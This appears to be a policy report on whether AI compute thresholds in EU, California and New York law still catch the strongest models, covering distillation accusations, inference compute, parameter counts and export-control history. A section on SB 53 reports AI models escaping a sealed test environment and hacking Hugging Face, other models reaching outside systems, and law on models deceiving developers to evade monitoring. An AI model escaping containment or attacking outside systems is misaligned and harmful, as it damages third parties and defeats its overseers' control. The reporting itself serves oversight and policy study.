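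DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher model with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling a larger one called Behemoth.

Adding a teacher's training compute to each of its students' totals counts the same compute more than once. If a teacher trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP has ten students, that one run would be counted as 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Splitting the compute among the students is also hard. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that even with complete records nobody knows how to convert compute spent on one model into a share of another model's capability. New York's short-lived clause on distilled models avoided this problem by making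 distillation from a frontier model a reason for coverage in itself.

### How much do rivals gain from distillation?

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. OpenAI has also disclosed that it cut off such activity, according to 春夏冬's *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告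 OpenAIとアンソロピックも遮断を公表* (2026).

In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six companies and describing distillation as the core of their development strategy. The advisory also calls DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the data the company obtained from American models. A low compute total could mislead a regulator in the same way.

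Both sides of this dispute accept that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made the same point in reply to the Alibaba accusation and called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The two sides disagree over permission and over how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. There is little public evidence about the size of that contribution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

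If the average exchange yields 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 151 million exchanges yield about 300 billion tokens. That is 2% of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta pretrained its smallest Llama 3 model, so Alibaba could not have replaced pretraining with these exchanges. Post-training needs far less text. In an example from Erben and colleagues, one stage of post-training for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, used about 150 million tokens, a two-thousandth of what the exchanges would yield. Copied answers could therefore matter a great deal for reasoning, coding and tool use, and much less for a model's general knowledge.

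The advisory's account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 and R1 in mind, but distilling GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 can't explain the original versions' performance. Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same student model with and without the teacher's answers, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

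The student model falls below a fixed threshold either way, but the answer still matters for policy. If these companies mostly rely on distillation, they need continued access to stronger models, and American developers could slow them by detecting and blocking the accounts used for it. If their low compute totals mostly reflect efficient training, blocking accounts will achieve little.

### Synthetic data and reward models

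Developers can train a model on synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, without trying to copy a particular teacher model. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining, though the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers call that an extreme case. They also mention Kimi K2, whose developers used models to generate practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Compute used to design such environments, or to filter and rewrite existing data, is hard to assign to any one training run.

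A small amount of well-chosen synthetic data can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow skill. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Small models tuned in this way still seem less flexible than larger ones across different subjects, but a narrow skill may be enough to create the specific danger a regulator is worried about.

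Reinforcement learning needs something to score a model's answers. A computer can check a sum or run a program, but for most tasks developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer or which solutions are correct. The quality of its scores limits what the main model can learn. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A reward model's parameters are not part of the finished product, so the compute total usually excludes its training.

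How much that omission matters varies greatly. In the Tülu example, tuning the model on pairs of better and worse answers raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2 but took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a negligible addition to the 4 × 10^25 used in the original training. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count limited to the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models that practise on problems by writing many long attempts are also coming to use more of their training compute on generating attempts relative to learning from them.

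### Reasoning, repeated attempts and tools

Laws count the operations used in reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems step by step and receives a reward for correct answers. But they count every operation equally, even though an operation used in reasoning training has often added far more capability than one used in pretraining.

The standard examples are now old. Between GPT-4o and o1-high, two OpenAI models from 2024, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers estimated that the added training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. They were guessing at the amount and at whether o1 was built on GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question.

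R1-Zero is an experimental model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The two together come to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so R1-Zero would have been below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even with all of its reasoning training counted.

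Reasoning compute was then growing tenfold every three to five months. That rate could not last, because a training stage that starts with a tenth of pretraining's compute matches it after one tenfold increase, and the two must then compete for the same chips. Reasoning still matters in newer data, but the acceleration that Epoch AI linked to it disappeared when models had only five attempts and no outside tools. Some of the recent progress therefore seems to depend on the attempts and tools a model has when it runs.

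A training compute total leaves out the compute used at inference, which can vary widely for the same model. Suppose a dense model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, for a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If a user instead runs 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, inference takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much, while the training total stays the same. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because longer texts add computation that this formula ignores. The user could treat three million problems this way before inference used as much compute as training.

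Repetition helps most when someone can recognise a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. An attacker breaking into a computer network knows when an attempt has worked. Someone designing a toxin has no quick and safe way to check, so repeated sampling is much less useful there. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons, so this calculation overestimates the chance of success. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe accuracy as generally rising in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute, so each equal gain takes several times more compute than the one before.

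Software built around a model is even harder to include in a compute total. Claude Code, for example, turns Anthropic's models into a much more capable programming assistant by giving them tools and access to files. The added capability comes from the software's design, which nobody has a way to express in FLOP. Ansari adds the legal complication that different parties may train a model, build a product with it and use it, so the developer may not know at training time how much inference compute or which tools the model will eventually use.

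### What the EU counts

The EU has the most detailed public rules for counting compute. The preamble to the AI Act refers to compute used in activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

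| Use of compute | Counted toward the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including text that the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or starts from | Yes |
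| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and similar helpers | No |
| Safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Running the model after release | No |

Whether a model crosses the compute threshold can depend on how synthetic data is counted. In the invented distillation example, suppose the developer keeps only one answer in five. The teacher must then generate 10 trillion tokens, which takes 10^25 FLOP, and the student's total rises to just above the threshold. If the same text were publicly accessible, the total would drop back to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic text because developers may be unable to distinguish that text from the rest of the internet. The student's developer may also be unable to calculate the total, because the owner of a closed teacher model rarely discloses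 its size.

Erben and colleagues would instead count outputs that a teacher produces for one particular student in training, such as its probabilities, but not text that anyone could reuse. Under their approach, reusable text is like a textbook, since we don't count the author's education as part of the reader's. They acknowledge, however, that the Act's preamble explicitly includes synthetic data.

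Measurement error is a smaller problem. A provider can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, or by using the 6ND formula. In the 23 cases where Erben and colleagues could compare the two methods, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Errors of that size matter only for a model close to the threshold, whereas leaving out the teacher changed the total in the example by a factor of more than 20.

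Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations, which could cause larger discrepancies. Erben and colleagues convert the energy savings into operations and suggest that the coefficient in 6ND could fall from 6 to about 0.16 for such a model, cutting the reported total by a factor of 38. The Commission instead tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

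*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to stay below a compute threshold, and these rules block some of them. A developer who reuses parts of other models or enlarges a trained one must count the compute that went into the inherited parameters. Extra inference is not counted because it happens after deployment. The amount of training it can replace varies by task, so a simple exchange rate between training and inference compute would not solve the problem.

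The remaining route is to fine-tune a smaller existing model. If the original provider does this, the European Commission treats the fine-tuning as part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run, and adds the compute to the model's total. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about a fifth, so an outside company could have produced the same jump from 10% to 71% without taking on a provider's duties.

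The rule of one third protects thousands of small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, and a much lower limit would apply to many of them. But like the threshold itself, the rule is based on the assumption that a small amount of compute makes only a small difference.

Enforcement depends largely on what companies report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check whether a developer had used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

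### The number of parameters

Parameter count was once a reasonable guide to a language model's ability, because developers trained models of a given size on broadly similar amounts of text. The AI Act still reflects that period. Under its Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines translate this into an indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. That figure was still current in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

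The Commission's examples show why it made the change. It estimated the compute used to train eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters. One with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of one billion parameters would include only the first model, while the compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP includes only the second. The choice of examples also influenced the threshold. An earlier draft proposed a different value and included several academic models below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later removed those models because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

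The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Developers train small models on so much text because they pay for the extra training once, while a smaller model saves money on every answer. The more people use a model, the stronger the incentive to put capability into fewer parameters. Distillation improves small models further.

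Mixture-of-experts models raise the question of which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion in total but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Its training on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only the active parameters are counted, which is below the EU threshold, and about 6 × 10^25 if all of them are, which is far above it. Erben and colleagues explain that only the active count is correct for compute, because inactive parameters are not used in any operations. The total determines how much memory the model needs and affects how much information it can store. Neither count alone indicates capability. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, overtook the company's earlier 72-billion-parameter model.

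The best-known attempt to measure the drift in parameter count is the "densing law", which Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed in December 2024. They defined a model's capability density as

ρ = N_eff / N

A model's density is N_eff divided by N, where N is its actual number of parameters and N_eff is the number that a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its benchmark scores. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

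The researchers trained a series of small reference models and fitted two curves, one relating model size and training data to prediction error, and the other relating prediction error to benchmark scores. They could then work backwards from any model's known scores to its N_eff. Among open models released since early 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase each year.

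A twelvefold yearly increase in density does not mean that compute efficiency rises as fast. The method assumes that the reference models trained on a trillion tokens. If a newer model trained on 15 trillion, the method counts the benefit of the extra data as better use of parameters, even though training on that data took more compute. The reference models were also much smaller than most of the models in the comparison, so N_eff is an extrapolation, and it becomes unreliable when scores approach the top of a benchmark. Test questions that leak into the training data also raise density.

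The trend also cannot continue for long. If the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability kept falling twelvefold a year, a model with about 60 million parameters would match a 100-billion-parameter model after three years, and it is hard to see how so few parameters could hold the same range of knowledge. The densing law is therefore a poor basis for setting a new parameter threshold, though it is good evidence that one written in 2023 soon went out of date.

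### Where new capabilities first appear

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but reply that new capabilities still appear first in large training runs. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers expect this to remain true, even though they describe inputs that compute measures leave out. Distillation needs a teacher model, which someone has to train. Reasoning training works well only on a strong base model. When methods improve, the leading companies have tended to spend the savings on larger runs, so the most capable models have remained among the most expensive.

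For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time instead of tracking a particular level of capability. The argument is persuasive, but it only supports ranking models by compute against their contemporaries, not setting a fixed FLOP threshold. A company can lead the field with total compute below a legal threshold, as Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models and 10^26 FLOP suggests. The ranking also becomes less reliable if competitors divide their compute very differently between pretraining, reasoning and synthetic data.

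The reply is weaker for models that come later. A regulator who examines the first model with a dangerous skill learns that the skill exists and roughly when to expect it elsewhere. The distilled models and fine-tuned copies that follow may have small compute totals and fewer safeguards. Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the models they copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim, but the mechanism is plausible, because a developer who collects a model's answers about programming or chemistry doesn't need to collect its refusals.

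## Do the compute thresholds in law still catch the strongest models?

Compute thresholds work only if the strongest models keep coming from the largest training runs. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models had stayed below the 10^26 threshold, and two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems without triggering any duty under California's frontier AI law. The compute threshold explains the first of these gaps in the law's coverage, but at most part of the second.

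### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. McCandlish said the same on X. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a user of the online forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

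With that addition, the figure matches California's way of counting fairly closely. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are therefore probably not frontier models under California law, and New York's definition will also exclude them when it takes effect in January. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to SB 53 by the law firm Orrick, points to the opposite problem, that more models could cross the threshold over time as computing technology advances and investment continues.

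SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic probably has at least one. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply only to frontier models. Anthropic could therefore release a new Claude model below 10^26 FLOP without doing either, although in practice it publishes long safety reports on its models.

Kaplan's post does not give a total for any single model or explain how the compute was counted. The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may well be the strongest models. It is also unclear whether the totals include the compute a larger Claude used to generate training text for a smaller one, which the EU would count if the text is not public. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic has kept for internal use. Anthropic also has an interest in the disclosure, which supports its lobbying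 for a lower threshold. Still, the company knows its own totals, and the statement amounts to an admission that state law does not cover much of what it sells.

It also fits what Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company said Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. They may have been, but a model several times the size of Sonnet 3.7 could still fall short of 10^26 FLOP.

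### Why outside estimates were too high

People outside a company usually have to estimate a model's training compute to tell whether it crosses a legal threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who often posts such estimates on LessWrong, revised several of them in reply to backslashN. Nesov starts with the price Anthropic charges per token, makes assumptions about its profit margin and how efficiently it uses its chips, and infers how many parameters are active for each token. Nesov then estimates the training compute by assuming a ratio of training tokens to active parameters.

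For the Opus 4 models, Anthropic's large models of late 2025 and 2026, Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

Two plausible changes in the inputs cut the estimate of the models' compute by a factor of four, from three times California's threshold to below it. Nesov now thinks that Anthropic used half as many chips as the earlier estimate implied and ran them on 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers. An H100 chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so even someone who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic had used, and for how long, could be wrong by a factor of two if they didn't know the number format.

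*My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier discussion on LessWrong, uses a different method to estimate the training compute of Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. It starts with the hardware a leading company had in late 2025. About 200,000 H100s can perform 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, three months of that comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the estimate for Mythos is about 10^27. This is the compute a company could have used if it had given a large cluster to one training run for all three months. Anthropic may have used much of that capacity for experiments or for serving customers instead.

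| Training run | Earlier outside estimate (FLOP) | Nesov's figure after the disclosure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 models | 3 × 10^26 | About 7 × 10^25 |
| Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest released models | About 10^27 | 3 × 10^26, as a supposition |
| Anthropic's next large run, due in January 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 |

If the right-hand column is roughly correct, the 10^26 threshold still catches the largest model that Anthropic sells and will catch its successor, but it misses the models just behind them. Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably all below the threshold and that Opus 5.0 may have been too. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would catch all of these models by a wide margin.

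The commenter backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms freely, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier to run than the planners had assumed, so a pause in development could not last as long.

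Nesov says it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. At the tenfold yearly decline that Anson Ho considers most likely, the requirement would fall to 10^25 FLOP a year later. At a threefold yearly decline, that would take about two years. Those rates assume that others learn the methods. Anthropic's totals show what Anthropic can do with less than 10^26 FLOP, and a covert project without its techniques and data would need more compute to do the same.

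### Was the compute line to blame for the Hugging Face gap?

In July 2026, two unreleased models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sealed-off test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that no rule required OpenAI to disclose the incident and that it did so voluntarily. The amount of compute used to train the models is not public.

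McCandlish cites California's own review of its AI laws for the view that the 10^26 threshold by itself kept incidents like this one out of scope. That may be true, but changing the threshold would not have been enough to bring this incident into scope, because other conditions in SB 53 also excluded it. The public broadcaster KQED reports that developers have to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

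The text of SB 53 is slightly broader than that. It has four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations applies only to this fourth category, and only to tests designed to elicit such deception. If OpenAI was testing for something else, such as hacking skill, a lawyer could argue that the exception did not apply. But the state took the view that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

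| Condition in SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| The model took more than 10^26 operations to train | Unknown |
| The developer has trained, or started to train, a model that large | Probably met |
| The developer earns more than $500 million a year (for the heavier duties only) | Met |
| The event caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involved the kind of deception described above | Not met, in the state's view |

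The revenue test decides who must publish a safety framework, but every frontier developer, large or small, must report an incident within 15 days, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025). OpenAI's size therefore made no difference to its duty to report. The same analysis lists three concessions the bill's sponsors made to opponents: raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last two each narrowed what the state would hear about, so reversing only one would leave a gap.

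Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have made OpenAI report the hack, but changing the definition of an incident would have if the models were above 10^26. The public would still have learned little from a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill. The report would mainly have helped the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports and could have warned other companies.

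SB 53 does require large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only internally. But a summary of expected risks is a poor substitute for a report that a model has just broken into someone else's servers, and this requirement also applies only to developers with models above the 10^26 threshold.

The Hugging Face hack was one of several such incidents. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems, and Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 covered none of these incidents, according to Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article. The public learned of them all from the companies or the press. KQED points out that nobody in government knows how often models in development have done something similar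 without the company disclosing it.

### What California might change

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such conduct would count even if it harmed nobody. But the proposal, as Constantin describes it, still concerns frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could do exactly what OpenAI's models did and stay outside the amended law.

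Extending the law to cover training also makes the compute threshold harder to apply. A model's total compute grows as training proceeds, so a model that will finish at 2 × 10^26 FLOP is below the 10^26 threshold for the first half of its run. SB 53 handles this for developers by counting the compute they intend to use. An amended incident rule would need to count intended compute for models too, or it would exempt early versions of a model, which the developer knows least about.

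The state's review appeared in November. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), names four outside experts who advised on the review and outlines its main proposals. The state would write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development.

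Standards for "all AI companies", taken literally, would have no threshold, so they would no longer depend on 10^26. They would also produce the most false alarms, since thousands of firms that adapt existing models would have to comply. The legislature will probably need a threshold for expensive duties, such as independent testing, even if it drops the threshold for incident reports. An incident report costs nothing until something goes wrong, so it is the easiest duty to extend to smaller models.

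Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed its predecessor, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 required outside audits, and its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so it might well have caught the hack. But it would have missed the same Claude models, because it also used a compute threshold of 10^26, combined with a training cost above $100 million. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold.

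### How many models are above each line?

A threshold can also catch harmless models, but this error is harder to measure because nobody has a list of such models. Researchers can at least count how many models a threshold covers. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 FLOP, and during 2024 developers had announced about two a month. Even if that pace only held steady, there would be about 65 by December 2026.

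In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Adding two models a month from June 2025 would bring the total to about 114, so reaching the lower end of the range requires no acceleration, while reaching the upper end requires nearly seven a month. For 10^26 FLOP, the forecast was 45 to 148 models. Kumar and Manning also expected each year to add more models than the one before, as more companies could afford training runs of a given size.

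Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to lean towards the lower end of the range for the number of models above 10^26. Nesov's old estimate would have put four versions of Opus above that line, but they now appear to belong below it. If other companies have also found ways to improve their models without larger training runs, the number of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly than the number that match them in capability.

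The number of models a threshold covers depends on what counts as one model. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep training the same underlying model after its first release, so successive versions of Opus may share one original run. If four versions did, counting releases would give four models, while counting original runs would give one. The European guidelines count original runs. The regulator's workload depends on which count a law uses, and so does any claim that a threshold covers too many models.

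A large count also doesn't prove that a threshold is catching the wrong models, and individual cases are better evidence. EU law presumes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, poses systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 came out six months later and is much better at mathematics and science, but it took only about a tenth as much compute and falls below the threshold. No single compute threshold could include R1 and exclude Llama. Lowering it far enough to catch R1 would bring in many weaker models, and raising it enough to exclude Llama would let more models like R1 through.

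Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload stable. But if the largest run is now at 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the year's Claude models would fall below it.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as the EU's. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized the draft in an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David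 Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that at the end of November he argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can afford compliance more easily than their smaller competitors.

The figure of a hundredth is right only if "the frontier" means the largest training runs. Kaplan's disclosure shows that a model can advance the frontier of capability with less than 10^26 FLOP. For such a model, 10^25 FLOP is more than a tenth of the training compute, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. Sacks's comparison depends on compute and capability still rising together, which is the point in dispute.

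The objection about smaller firms is stronger. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that run costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 costs about $140 million. A well-funded startup could afford the smaller run. If performance per dollar improved by 40% a year, the cost of that run would fall to about $5 million in three years. Outside testing would be a much greater financial burden for a company spending that much on its main training run than for Anthropic.

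Restricting the law to large developers addresses most of this concern for now. In California, a startup with less than $500 million in revenue avoids the heavier duties however much compute it uses. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the limit, so a large company cannot avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary (McGuireWoods, *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). A test based on spending or valuation would reach startups much earlier, because AI companies often raise and spend a great deal before they sell anything. Sacks's warning of "eventually" is fair for both tests, because a fixed dollar limit will cover more companies as the industry grows, just as a fixed FLOP limit covers more models.

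A test based on company size can miss a dangerous model trained by a small company, and distillation and cheaper training methods make this more likely every year. California's law sensibly places lighter duties on every developer above its compute threshold and heavier ones on the large companies among them. The same split with a threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered most of the Claude models that California's law now misses, while requiring little of a startup whose models are safe.

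The evidence of 2026 favours the lower threshold of 10^25 if crossing it only means publishing test results and reporting incidents. But if developers must wait for official permission to train or release a model, a startup could lose its place in the market because of a false alarm. Sacks's objection would then be strong, and a regulator would need better evidence of danger than a compute total before making anyone wait.

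## How long do limits on chip performance keep their meaning?

Under US export controls, an American manufacturer needs a licence to sell its fastest AI chips to a buyer in China, and from October 2022 until January 2026 it could expect a refusal. The United States began limiting exports of computing power long before 2022, starting with whole computers. Four of the seven limits it set between 1994 and 2002 lasted 13 months or less.

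### The MTOPS limits

Officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated each processor's peak speed from its design, adjusted that speed for the length of the numbers the processor handled, and combined the results into one score for the computer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) dates the first definition to 1992, when the Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised it to 1,500 MTOPS.

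From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The table's figures from that year on are the limits for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Military buyers faced lower limits until 2000.

| Limit (MTOPS) | Start | End | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 24 February 1994 | 25 January 1996 | 23 months |
| 7,000 | 25 January 1996 | 3 August 1999 | 42 months |
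| 12,300 | 3 August 1999 | 1 February 2000 | 6 months |
| 20,000 | 1 February 2000 | 13 October 2000 | 8 months |
| 28,000 | 13 October 2000 | 19 January 2001 | 3 months |
| 85,000 | 19 January 2001 | 5 March 2002 | 13 months |
| 190,000 | 5 March 2002 | 24 April 2006 | 50 months |

The dates come mostly from official notices, including rules in the Federal Register (1999, 2000) and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). For the rise to 20,000 MTOPS, the table uses the announcement date. The limit rose from 195 MTOPS in February 1994 to 190,000 in March 2002, doubling about every ten months.

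The limit rose so often because officials tied it to the market. The Commerce Department said it aimed to keep the limit just above the performance that a risky buyer could already get from suppliers outside the United States. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that officials chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because they expected ordinary computers with eight processors to reach 26,000 by early 2001.

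But engineers had already built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. A cluster divides a problem among many ordinary computers joined by a network. Each of those computers was below the limit, so a foreign laboratory could buy them all without a licence and assemble a machine two and a half times as powerful as the limit allowed. MTOPS was also a poor guide to the speed of a single computer, because the measure depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and left out how fast the computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors.

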